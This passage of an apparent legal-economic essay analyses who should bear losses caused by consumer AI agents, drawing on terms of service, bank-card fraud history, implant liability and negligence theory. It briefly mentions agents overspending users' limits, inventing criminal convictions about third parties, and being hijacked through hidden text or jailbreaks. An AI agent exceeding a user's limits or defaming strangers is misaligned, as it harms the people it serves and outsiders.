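The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms covers standard terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's disadvantage. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit liability for death or injury, inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the company performs badly, or force consumers into certain kinds of arbitration.

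Under EU law, an unfair term does not bind the consumer. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about a Spanish car loan, that a national court may not replace an unfair term with a milder version. A company that caps its liability too low therefore risks having no cap at all, which gives it a reason to set a higher one.

This probably explains much of the difference between Anthropic's two sets of terms. The European version does not limit liability for fraud or for death or injury caused by negligence, and it preserves the consumer's legal right to a service that works as described. But it makes the user responsible for all the agent's actions and caps most other claims at €100 or six months' fees.

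A German ticket buyer would have a good chance of defeating that cap if the provider had been grossly negligent, because Germany's Civil Code forbids standard terms that limit liability for gross negligence. He could also argue that keeping to a spending limit is so central to a shopping agent that the provider cannot limit its liability for failing to do so to almost nothing. If a European user lost private data because of a defect, the new product liability directive would override any cap.

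### Safety promises that contradict the terms

Some providers, such as Meta, promise that their agent asks before making a purchase. If a provider made that promise knowing that its agent often failed to ask, a clause making users responsible for every purchase would not protect it from a regulator. The FTC's policy since 1983 has been that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim, because many people read only the headline.

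The Ninth Circuit applied this approach in 2006 to a company that had mailed cheques for about $3.50 to small businesses. Cashing one signed the business up for a monthly internet service, as disclosed in small print on the back. The court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the small print was true.

OpenAI's terms for Dots could raise a similar question. The company promotes an agent that keeps working after the user closes the app, but the terms require the user to review what it does. These are compatible if the agent stops to ask at the right moments, but they become harder to reconcile as OpenAI lets the agent do more without asking.

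The arbitration clause and the cap do not bind a regulator, because it has not agreed to the terms. California also lets consumers sue over false claims about goods and services, and voids any waiver of that right. The ticket buyer could use this law if he chose the agent because of a promise about spending limits, though he might have to arbitrate the claim. A prominent warning beside the promise would help the company more than a clause in its terms. OpenAI benefited in *Walters* in the same way, because the journalist had seen its warnings.

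### An award passed back to the user

Suppose the homeowner's agent came from a company with Anthropic's US terms. The builder sues the company for libel and wins $30,000, and the company spends $70,000 on lawyers. Anthropic's terms require users to cover losses and reasonable legal fees arising from their use of the agent's "Actions", so on its face this indemnity would let the company bill the homeowner $100,000. She would be paying for a libel she did not write, even though a court might have found that she took reasonable care to prevent it.

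She would have good arguments against paying. California courts often refuse to apply a general indemnity to a company's own active negligence unless the wording clearly covers it, and this clause does not mention the company's negligence. She could also argue that the clause is unconscionable, since few people would expect a chatbot subscription to make them responsible for the company's losses. No AI company appears to have enforced such a clause against a private user, and doing so would attract bad publicity.

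OpenAI does not ask private users in the US for an indemnity, and Anthropic does not ask for a general one in Europe. Both companies still sell their products in those markets, so the clause is hardly essential to their business.

The cap can hurt the homeowner even without an indemnity. If the builder sued only her and won $30,000, she might ask the provider to reimburse her because its software invented the conviction. The provider would reply that the cap limited what it owed her to $100 or a few months' fees.

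### Websites that restrict agents

An agent's user often has a contract with the site the agent visits, as well as with the agent's provider. Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity that Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to act transparently in its store, and accused Perplexity of disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome. The shopper has agreed to those conditions too. If Perplexity disguises her agent, she may be in breach because of a decision she cannot see.

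A shop would struggle to prove that an ordinary purchase by an agent cost it anything, so a lawsuit is unlikely. The greater risk to the user is losing the account, which may hold gift card balances, loyalty points and years of digital purchases. Resy has threatened to delete the accounts of people who use agents.

A ban is less certain to bind someone who has no account. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms that a customer could reach only through a link at the bottom of the page, because nothing showed that he knew about them. But an agent may tick an "I agree" box to finish its task. Under state laws on electronic contracts, that click can bind the agent's user, even to terms that forbid agents.

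A user whose agent breaks a site's rules can also breach her contract with the agent provider. Anthropic's US users promise that they have every permission needed for the agent to act. If a shop sued a provider with such terms, as Amazon sued Perplexity, the provider could in theory use the indemnity to recover its costs from the users who sent the agent there. Anthropic also bans most bot access to its own consumer services, so a user who told a Dot to operate Claude would probably break Anthropic's terms.

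Some shops accept agents but leave the risk of mistakes with the customer. Futurism's *Damaged Goods* reports that before Target introduced a shopping assistant that runs on Google's Gemini, it changed its terms so that the assistant's purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you". If a customer disputed a payment, Target could show this wording to the bank. A federal statute voids any agreement in which a consumer gives up rights over debit card payments, but it helps the customer only if the payment was unauthorised. When an agent overspends, the ordinary rules probably lead to the same result as Target's terms.

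### Whether users should bear the risk

Providers can argue that limiting their liability keeps prices down. One user's agent might miss a $50 restaurant booking, and another's might miss the deadline for an offer on a house. If the provider had to cover both losses in full, it would have to charge everyone more, and the first user would help pay for the second one's risk. The user also knows what is at stake and can keep approval switched on for important tasks. An English court used similar reasoning in *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), holding that a carrier that delivered a mill's broken shaft late did not owe the mill's lost profits, because it had not known that the mill could not run without the shaft.

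This argument is persuasive for unusual losses, but much less so for the ticket buyer. He told the agent his spending limit, so the provider did not have to guess what was at stake. The provider could also have easily enforced the limit, which the buyer had no way to do himself.

The argument also assumes that users knowingly accept the risk in return for a lower price. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to 90 online software shops and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from the position of an EU consumer and noted that people do not understand such terms well, even though the terms are legally binding.

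Even users who read the terms can't judge the risk, because the terms disclose the liability cap but not how often the agent fails. If the agent overspends by $1,500 on one purchase in 10,000, someone who makes ten purchases a month bears an average loss of $1.50 a month. Some people would accept that risk for a subscription that cost $2 less, but they would need to know the failure rate, and the provider is the one that can measure it.

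Users control their instructions and permissions, but a duty to review every action is hard to meet if people approve by reflex, as Meta's executives told Axios users do. The price argument does not apply to the builder, because he never bought the product and does not benefit from a cheaper subscription.

Competition may improve the terms where customers can see the difference. Meta advertises Muse as the first agent covered by the purchase protections of Stripe's Link, which include free returns and cover for lost or damaged items on eligible purchases. These protections would help a user whose agent ordered the wrong lamp. None of the protections Meta lists clearly covers non-refundable tickets that arrived as ordered but cost $1,500 too much.

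## What happened to safety when liability moved: bank cards and medical implants

Most terms of service leave users with the cost of an agent's mistakes. If the law moved that cost to providers, they might build safer agents, or they might stop offering them. Consumer agents are too new for anyone to have measured either effect, but two older industries offer some evidence. American and British banks followed different rules on disputed cash withdrawals, and American makers of medical implants lost many suppliers after a wave of lawsuits.

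### Disputed withdrawals in America and Britain

In 1970 the US Congress capped a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. A 1978 law set limits for debit cards and required the bank to prove that the customer had authorised a disputed payment. A New York judge took a similar approach in *Judd v. Citibank* (1980). Dorothy Judd denied making several withdrawals from cash machines, and Citibank replied that its system could not be wrong. The judge sided with Judd, because a customer cannot be expected to find the fault in a bank's computers.

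British banks also claimed that their systems were infallible, and for years they usually got away with it. They told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have used the card. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* describes a policeman who came home from holiday to find six withdrawals, totalling £460, that he did not remember making. When he complained, his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank had 150 to 200 other disputed transactions and had investigated none of them. The manager who gave the bank's technical evidence had written the system twenty years earlier. The court convicted the policeman anyway, though he later won an appeal.

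Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, studied cash machine fraud in 1992 as an expert for hundreds of customers who were suing British banks. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, and found that most frauds exploited simple blunders, not weaknesses in the codes that protected PINs. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* argues that banks made the problem worse by denying every complaint. Dishonest staff knew they were unlikely to be caught, and the banks kept no central record of complaints that might have revealed a pattern.

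US banks suffered much less fraud than British banks and spent less on security, according to Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*. In high-risk cities, they put cameras on cash machines, which could show who had made a withdrawal. British banks bought more specialised hardware to protect PINs. Anderson concluded that they wanted it mainly to point to when fighting customers' claims.

False claims cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year, though British bankers feared that refunding everyone who complained would lead to a huge number of them.

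Anderson was working for the customers and gives no fraud rates for the two countries, so the size of the difference is hard to check. His explanation is more convincing, because a bank, unlike its customers, can find and fix a fault in its own system. British banks later tried to shift some losses to customers by contract. In 2000 Gladman, a security consultant, and his co-authors warned that some banks' terms for telephone and online banking could make customers liable for payments they had not authorised.

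The American system did not stay ahead. Hayashi (2019), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compared card fraud in the United States, Australia, France and Britain and found that the United States had the highest overall rate. One reason was that American banks and shops were slow to adopt chip cards. Chips did little until shops bought terminals that could read them, and shops had little reason to buy terminals while banks paid for most counterfeit fraud.

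### The 2015 chip-card rule

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies the stripe has a working duplicate. A chip generates a new code for each payment, which makes the chip almost impossible to copy.

In 2011 and 2012 the American card networks announced that, from 1 October 2015, they would change who paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. They did this through their own rules, not a statute. Hayashi (2025) explains the change in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*. Suppose a thief uses a counterfeit card to buy a $600 television. If the bank had issued the real card with a chip but the shop could read only magnetic stripes, the shop would bear the loss. If both had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank would still bear it. Cardholders' liability did not change.

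Shops responded quickly. According to Visa figures reported by PYMNTS, the number of merchant locations accepting chip cards grew from about 392,000 when the switch began to more than 3.5 million within a few years, or about 75% of US storefronts. Chip payments rose from less than 5% of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

Visa (2018) reported that counterfeit fraud fell 82% at shops that had installed chip terminals, but thieves could still use copied cards elsewhere. Federal Reserve (2018) figures, which cover all shops and all types of in-person card fraud, show a fall of 23%, from 12.17 cents per $100 spent in 2015 to 9.34 cents in 2016. Over the same year, fraud in remote payments, such as online purchases, rose 21%, from 15.45 to 18.71 cents per $100, and the overall rate of card fraud was nearly flat.

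Some thieves probably switched from copying cards to using stolen card numbers online, where chips offer no protection. But card fraud was already growing before the rule changed. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) counts 30.4 million fraudulent payments by credit card in 2015, more than twice the 2012 figure of 14.0 million. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration*, found that online debit card fraud rose gradually over the following decade. In many other countries, by contrast, online card fraud had surged suddenly after they adopted chips.

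The long-term results in shops were disappointing too. American debit payments run on two kinds of network. Visa, Mastercard and similar networks traditionally relied on signatures, while networks such as STAR began as cash machine networks and rely mostly on PINs. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2026) extends the fraud figures to 2023.

| Debit card fraud in shops, in cents per $100 spent | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
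|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Lost or stolen cards, signature networks | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Counterfeiting on the signature networks fell to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose. Hayashi suspects that criminals stole card data with hidden readers and made copies with deliberately damaged chips, so that shop terminals would read the magnetic stripe instead.

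A chip proves that a card is genuine but not that the person holding it is the owner, so a chip alone doesn't stop fraud with lost and stolen cards. Many countries introduced chips together with PINs, but the American signature networks kept signatures, then stopped requiring them in 2018. A shop could generally avoid liability for counterfeits by installing a chip terminal, whether or not it asked for a PIN, so the liability rule did much more to spread chips than PINs.

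Even the PIN networks had an in-store fraud rate of 5.1 cents per $100 in 2023, compared with 1.0 cent for cards in Australia and 0.7 cents in the European Economic Area. The Kansas City Fed also credits Australia and France with cutting online fraud through measures such as stronger identity checks and replacing card numbers with tokens. ChatGPT Wallet now uses tokens in the same way.

Cardholders' own losses have also risen, although neither the law nor the networks changed their protection between 2011 and 2021. On the signature networks, cardholders lost 2.5 cents per $100 to fraud in shops in 2021, and this rose by another 0.8 cents by 2023. Hayashi does not know why. Customers may be reporting fraud later, or banks may have become stricter about refunds. If banks are stricter, a legal cap protects customers less than it appears to.

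### The jaw implants and the plastic suppliers

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Each joint contained about five cents' worth of plastic from DuPont, a large chemical company. Surgeons then noticed that the joints were breaking up inside patients, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients sued DuPont, which could afford to pay. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports 651 lawsuits by 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from the plastic, won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

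Suppliers faced similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, as did Dow Chemical and Dow Corning in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued. Many of the others demanded indemnities from their customers and wanted proof that the customers had enough insurance to honour them. Anthropic's US terms now also require users to indemnify the company.

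Galasso and Luo, economists at the University of Toronto and Harvard Business School, studied how this affected the invention of new implants. They counted patents by application year, from 1985 to 1995, in almost 2,700 narrow categories of medical device. They classed a category as implants if a computer search found implant-related words in at least 80% of its patents. The other categories were the comparison group. Galasso and Luo left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants could themselves have discouraged research.

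Before 1990, patenting in the two groups followed similar trends, with implant categories averaging 0.52 fewer patents a year than the other categories. From 1990 onwards, the other categories averaged 2.06 patents a year, so implant categories would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. They averaged 0.56 fewer than that, or 36% below the expected level. The effect grew over time, as more suppliers left the market.

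The loss of suppliers was probably a main cause of the fall in patenting, though not necessarily the only one. Manufacturers might also have patented less because they feared being sued themselves, so Galasso and Luo compared American firms with foreign ones. Both faced American liability law when they sold in the United States, but foreign firms could more easily buy plastic from foreign suppliers. Patenting fell more at the American firms. The number of implant operations showed no clear drop, which suggests that patients had not become afraid of implants.

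DuPont's own patenting of the plastics involved did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of its business. The damage was to its customers, including manufacturers whose products had nothing wrong with them.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets suppliers of raw materials and components for implants get lawsuits dismissed early. The protection does not cover a supplier that helped design, test or make the implant, or one whose material was defective. Implant manufacturers remained liable. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years, but Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect. Manufacturers had also been finding other materials and offering suppliers better indemnities and insurance.

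A patent count does not measure safety. Galasso and Luo estimate that patients, hospitals and manufacturers lost at least $4.1 billion a year because some devices never appeared. The estimate does not fully account for the injuries that some of those devices might have caused, so patients as a whole may have lost less than it suggests.

Suing the manufacturer seems to have narrower effects than suing a shared supplier, whose withdrawal affects everyone who depends on it. Galasso and Luo's later study of leading medical device firms, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), found that firms introduced fewer new products in categories affected by lawsuits, even if they were not defendants. But the decline did not spread to other categories, and patenting did not slow.

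Manufacturers can also leave a market. Viscusi, an economist who studies risk, reports that ten of the thirteen companies making vaccines against five serious childhood diseases left because of rising liability costs. Congress responded in 1986 by limiting the companies' liability and setting up a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault. People injured by a vaccine could still be paid, whereas under the 1998 implant law, a patient had no one to sue if the manufacturer was bankrupt and the supplier was protected.

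### Moderate and very high liability costs

Liability does not always discourage invention. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. Among firms with low to moderate liability costs, those with higher costs did more research into new products, but the relationship reversed at very high costs. They estimated that, for a firm with average liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to the firm's size by 15%.

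A firm facing moderate liability can save money by developing a safer product. If the expected damages exceed what the product could earn, as they did for DuPont's plastic, the firm saves more by abandoning the product.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in Viscusi and Moore's data, because firms that launch many new products may attract more lawsuits. More research also doesn't necessarily make products safer. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi argues that American juries make awards too large and unpredictable for firms to work out which precautions are worth taking. He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who linked state laws limiting liability to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades.

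That study seriously challenges the idea that more liability means more safety. But it compared states whose laws and death rates may have differed for other reasons, and the laws included caps on damages for pain and suffering, which apply well beyond defective products. It provides little evidence about a rule requiring a company to refund a known amount.

### What carries over to overspending

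Of the two invented examples, the ticket example is closer to the bank card case. The agent provider designed the software, as the bank designed its cash machine system, and the user cannot inspect either. The loss is also easy to count, because the buyer had set a limit.

A provider that had to refund such losses would collect records of when its agent overspent, which British banks failed to do for phantom withdrawals. If the provider could always blame the user, it might instead spend its money on evidence that the user was at fault. An approval screen that people tap without reading could help provide that evidence, as PIN hardware did for the British banks.

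The chip rule also suggests that lawmakers should be careful about tying liability to a particular safeguard. If a provider could avoid paying by showing an approval screen, it would have good reason to add one but less reason to check the total against the user's limit.

The costs need not be enormous. At the invented error rate used earlier, overspending costs an average of 15 cents a purchase. On a $200 purchase, roughly the average on Muse, that is 7.5 cents per $100. This is about half the rate of in-person fraud on the signature debit networks in 2023, and card companies make money despite losses of that size.

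False claims might be a bigger problem with agents than they were for American banks. Someone who falsely denies withdrawing cash has to lie about a simple event, which a camera may have recorded. A user who regrets buying expensive seats can say that the agent misunderstood "good seats", and that may be impossible to disprove. False claims cost American banks little, but that is more reassuring for disputes over firm spending limits than for disputes over vague requests.

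Fraudsters also adapt to safeguards, unlike ordinary software errors. Stopping one agent from exceeding its limits does not cause the same error in other products, but criminals who hijack agents with hidden text could move to less protected products, as card thieves moved online.

### What carries over to model developers and false posts

Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence as a field where suppliers might withdraw. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model depends on that company much as Vitek depended on DuPont. If the start-up went bankrupt after its agent caused many losses, victims would seek compensation from the model developer. The developer might then refuse to supply its model for consumer agents, including well-designed ones, or demand insurance that small companies cannot afford.

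The comparison has limits. DuPont's plastic was a tiny part of its business, and DuPont had no say in how Vitek designed the joint. A model developer earns money each time an agent uses its model, can often see how customers use it, and can update it. When an agent invents a criminal conviction, the model may be the part that failed. A law like the 1998 one might therefore protect a developer that only supplied a sound model, but not one that helped design the agent or supplied a model with a known defect.

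Dots and Muse have no separate model supplier to drive away, but OpenAI or Meta could still withdraw its agent or disable the riskiest features.

The evidence is least useful for the review example. Card networks could change who paid because banks and merchants had agreed to their rules, and they gave everyone more than three years to prepare. The builder doesn't belong to such a network. His losses are also harder to measure than a stolen card payment, which appears on a statement with its amount. He knows of two cancelled orders, but neither he nor the provider can count any people who read the false review and called someone else.

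## Which allocation gives developers reason to build safer agents

American shops bought chip terminals when losses shifted to them, but plastics suppliers responded to the same kind of shift by no longer supplying implant makers. The economic theory of accident law helps predict how parties will respond to a rule. It compares what each party would save by taking a precaution with what the precaution would cost, and favours the rule with the lowest total cost of precautions, accidents and lawsuits.

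### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that each year an agent has a 0.2% chance per user of wrongfully costing a stranger $5,000, for instance by posting a false accusation. The expected harm is $10 per user. The provider can add a confirmation step that holds risky actions until the user approves them. This costs the provider $2 per user and cuts the chance to 0.08%, so the expected harm falls to $4. The user could instead watch the agent closely, which would take $30 worth of her time and cut the chance to 0.02%, or $1 of expected harm.

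The total cost is $10 with no precautions, $6 with the confirmation step and $31 with monitoring. Adding monitoring to the confirmation step would not be worthwhile either, because it would cost $30 and prevent at most $4 of harm. A good rule should therefore lead the provider to add the step without requiring the user to monitor the agent.

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) points out that this idea assumes one party can prevent the accident alone. The confirmation step prevents only 60% of the harm, but the provider is still clearly the better party to hold liable, because each dollar it spends prevents $3 of harm, while each dollar of the user's time prevents 30 cents.

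Courts rarely have such exact figures. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, therefore suggested that a court need only decide who is in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result. That is usually the agent provider, which can measure how often its product fails and change the design. Users may be unable to recognise a defect in an agent or fix one they have found, as Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*.

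### Five rules for the same loss

The table shows what happens under each rule if users can pay any damages in full.

| Who pays for the harm | Does the provider add the step? | Total cost per user | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | No | $10 | The victim |
| The user | Only if users will pay extra for it | $6 or $10 | The user |
| The provider, if negligent | Yes | $6 | The victim |
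| The provider, regardless of fault | Yes | $6 | The provider |
| Provider and user, half each | Yes | $6 | Both |

If the victim bears the loss, the provider would spend $2 on the precaution and save nothing. The builder in the review example might gladly pay for it, but he cannot know whose agent will write about him.

If the user is liable, she will not spend $30 on monitoring to save $9 in damages. But the confirmation step would save her $6, so she should be willing to pay up to $6 more for an agent that has it. The provider could add the step, charge her an extra $4 and leave both $2 better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when people can bargain easily, they will reach the cheapest solution whoever is liable. In Shavell's example, a factory's smoke does $1,000 of harm that a $100 filter would prevent. Even if the factory owes its neighbour nothing, the neighbour can pay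 it to install the filter.

Bargaining works only if the user knows what she is buying. Shavell explains that if customers cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, the careful company cannot charge more, so it has no reason to take care. Agent providers do not publish how often their products defame people. Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users should divide the risk by contract once lawmakers have clarified who is liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such contracts leave out the person harmed.

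One common test for negligence compares the probability of harm times its size (P × L) with the burden of preventing it (B). The step costs $2 and prevents $6 of expected harm by reducing the probability by 0.12 percentage points, so a provider that omits it is negligent and owes an average of $10 in damages. A provider that adds it spends $2 and owes no damages. By the same test, the user is not negligent if she doesn't spend $30 to prevent $9 of expected harm.

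Krook notes that developers may try to defeat this test by arguing that agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. But when a claimant is asking for one safeguard, the provider would have to show that the burden of the confirmation step outweighs the harm it prevents. Benefits that agents would still provide with the step in place are irrelevant to that comparison.

Under strict liability, the provider adds the step because spending $2 and paying $4 in damages is cheaper than paying $10. The victim also gets compensation for accidents that reasonable care did not prevent.

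Sharing the loss gives the provider reason to take the step if its share is large enough. If it bears half the loss, the step costs $2 and cuts its expected damages by $3, from $5 to $2. If it bears a quarter, the step saves only $1.50, so the provider leaves it out. In this example, the provider has to bear more than a third of the loss for the step to save more than it costs. A provider cannot be sure of its share beforehand if a jury will decide it, and jurors may choose percentages based on what those percentages will lead to. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research by Best and Donohue on states where victims who are mostly at fault recover nothing. Juries there were less likely to put a victim's share above 50% than juries in states where such a victim still recovers something.

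### How much people use agents

Negligence and strict liability both lead the provider to add the confirmation step, but strict liability raises the agent's price more. A careful provider's costs rise by $2 per user under negligence and by $6 under strict liability. Suppose someone would pay at most $3 above the agent's other costs. She would buy it under negligence, even though her use costs the provider and other people a combined $6, but not under strict liability.

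Shavell first developed this point in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, using the example of drivers and pedestrians. A driver who is liable only for carelessness will drive carefully but too often, because she does not pay for accidents that happen despite her care. If she must pay for every accident, she makes only the trips that are worth more to her than the harm they are likely to cause. Courts cannot easily consider the number of trips in a negligence case, because they would have to decide how many were reasonable.

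An agent provider can similarly adjust how much risky activity its agent engages in. If it had to pay for every false post, it might leave public posting switched off until a user asked for it. The homeowner's agent would then have emailed the builder but posted nothing publicly.

### Users who cannot pay

Now suppose that each user can pay only $1,000 of the $5,000. A liable user can then expect to pay $2 a year without the step and 80 cents with it. The step saves her $1.20, so she will not pay $2 for it, even if she understands the risk perfectly. Providers leave it out and the expected harm stays at $10, of which victims bear $8.

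This is the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people treat any liability above their assets as if it equaled their assets. In the worked example, a strictly liable user needs about $1,670 in assets before the step is worth $2 to her.

Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence, because taking enough care removes all liability. If the law treated a user as negligent for choosing an agent without the step, choosing one with it would save her the whole $2, so she would need only $1,000. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite result for precautions that cost money, because someone who would lose everything in an accident anyway loses nothing extra by having spent some of it on safety. This effect is tiny here because the chance of an accident is only 0.2%.

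If the provider is liable and can pay, the user's poverty does not affect its decisions about safety. The economist Pommey similarly concludes that it does not normally matter who pays a penalty within a firm, but that if an employee may be unable to pay, the regulator should penalize only the employer. A provider does not employ its users, but it can control the risk through the product's design. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, also proposes allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

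Some providers are judgment-proof too. For example, a start-up with 10,000 users and $30,000 in assets might expect 20 accidents and $100,000 in claims a year. Adding a safety step costing $20,000 would reduce that to eight accidents and $40,000 in claims. The start-up is likely to go bankrupt either way, so it has little reason to add the step.

### Malicious and reckless instructions

The provider is the cheapest avoider only as long as users give ordinary instructions. Suppose the homeowner tells her agent to do "whatever it takes" to make the builder pay and switches off the confirmation step. The provider's safeguard no longer has any effect, and the chance of a $5,000 loss rises to 2%, for an expected harm of $100. Monitoring would still cost her $30, but it would prevent $90 of expected harm if it cut the chance to 0.2%. A more careful instruction would have cost her nothing. She is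 now the cheapest avoider, as MJ Rathbun's operator was.

A malicious user might order the agent to post that the builder is a convicted fraudster, knowing that he is not. If there is a 50% chance that the post costs him $5,000, the expected harm is $2,500. The confirmation step would not stop the post because she would approve it. She could prevent the harm for free by not giving the order. If she has no money, the threat of damages will not deter her, and Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people in that position.

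The provider may still have a cheap way to prevent some of this harm. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, the average harm is 25 cents per user. A filter that stopped 80% of such posts would prevent 20 cents of harm per user, so it would be worth adding at 5 cents per user but not at $1. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly argues that a malicious prompt can relieve the developer of legal responsibility, but that the developer may still share the blame if its tool was too easy to exploit. Krook adds that a developer who blames a jailbreak (a trick to get around a model's safeguards) would have to prove who the user was and that they had used one.

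A strict liability rule could therefore include a defence for harm the user knowingly caused. The provider should have to prove that the user did so, because the provider has the logs.

### The case for strict provider liability

The strongest reason for strict liability is that the court needs to know only what harm the agent caused. To apply a negligence rule well, the court must also work out which precautions were worth taking and whether the provider took them, which requires knowing how to build an agent.

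The choice between strict liability and negligence matters most for precautions that outsiders cannot see. Suppose extra training costs $1 per user and, by making the model less likely to invent accusations, cuts expected harm from $4 to $2.50 per user. A strictly liable provider gains 50 cents per user by paying for the training, but a provider liable only for negligence gains nothing unless a court would notice that the training was missing.

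American product liability law developed partly because injured people had trouble proving what a manufacturer had done wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the law on design and warning defects has since moved back towards negligence. It argues that truly strict liability, the kind that applies to manufacturing defects, remains a viable option for AI.

Courts would find it hard to adopt such a rule for agents without legislation. Outside product liability, they usually impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting with explosives. The second requirement would exclude consumer agents, which millions of people now use, even if a court accepted that they were dangerous. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that this requirement is wrong.

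Strict liability also depends on victims making claims. If only one victim in four finds out what happened and sues, the step saves the provider $1.50 in expected damages, so the provider will not spend $2 on it. Shavell's solution is to divide damages by the share of victims who recover, which here would mean awarding $20,000 for a $5,000 loss. Labels that make agents traceable would solve the same problem without awarding anyone more than they lost.

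A court could also take away what the provider gained. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses proposals to use the law of unjust enrichment, under which a company must hand over profits it made unfairly at others' expense. A provider with a million users saves $2 million a year by leaving out the confirmation step. If it expected to lose that money, it would have no financial reason to omit the step. But a court would have to work out how much the provider had saved, so this approach is less simple than strict liability.

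### The case for negligence and safe harbours

Shavell cites estimates that administering the American liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. At that rate, strict liability in the worked example would cost $2 for the step, $4 in harm and $4 in legal costs. The total of $10 is no better than leaving the loss with the victim.

A negligence rule could keep the total close to $6 if everyone knew that the confirmation step was enough, because few victims would sue a provider that had it. But when the two sides disagree about what was reasonable, a negligence case costs more than one about harm alone. Strict liability would also be much cheaper, at $6.40, if the provider paid standard sums through a simple claims process and administration cost 10 cents per dollar. Shavell argues that rough averages often deter as well as exact damages, because companies seldom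 know beforehand how much a particular accident will cost.

A safe harbour makes the negligence standard more certain by protecting a company that takes the precautions listed in a statute. A small provider could read the list, add the confirmation step and know that it would not owe damages. This would be particularly useful for false posts, where the US Constitution limits liability without fault.

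The disadvantage, as with chip cards and PINs, is that the provider has no reason to do anything not on the list. It would add the $2 step but not the $1 training. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring a result, such as a maximum rate of overspending in an independent test, and by making the protection expire unless they renew it.

Negligence could come closer to strict liability if courts put more of the burden of proof on the provider. Yao prefers a fault-based approach but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where evidence is truly unavailable. He adds that a lack of evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logs. If the provider kept no record of why its agent accused the builder of fraud, a court could presume the provider was careless. For unwanted purchases, strict liability seems better because the loss is easy to measure and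 a refund raises no free speech question.

### Innovation and small developers

In the worked example, strict liability adds $6 a year to the cost of serving each user, or 50 cents a month, which is 2.5% of a $20 monthly subscription. The provider of a free product with 10 million users would have to recover $60 million a year from fees or advertising. Critics say strict liability would discourage new products, but if a provider cannot earn another 50 cents a month per user from an agent, the agent's benefits may not justify the harm it does to strangers.

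The objection is stronger if damages are unpredictable. A provider that expects to pay $4 per user can add that amount to the price. If a $5,000 loss might lead to a $5 million award, the provider may withdraw the product, as suppliers of implant materials did. Compensation should therefore stay close to the victim's actual loss, except where it has to be higher to make up for the many victims who never claim.

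Small developers have less money to pay damages and fewer users to spread the cost across. The state could require these developers to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve safety but may also exclude people whose activities are worthwhile. A start-up with an excellent product but only $30,000 might not qualify.

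A lower standard for small companies would protect them at their victims' expense, and might encourage large companies to leave the riskiest work to small ones. Kolt sees a similar danger in holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones, because OpenAI and Google might then avoid building specialised agents and leave the field to companies whose agents would be less reliable.

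Open-source developers who give their software away cannot raise its price to cover damages or add a confirmation step to a copy that someone else has modified. The EU's exemption for non-commercial software therefore seems sensible. Victims may get nothing if whoever runs the software at home has no money, but making volunteers liable would probably not get victims much money either.

### Over-cautious agents and careless users

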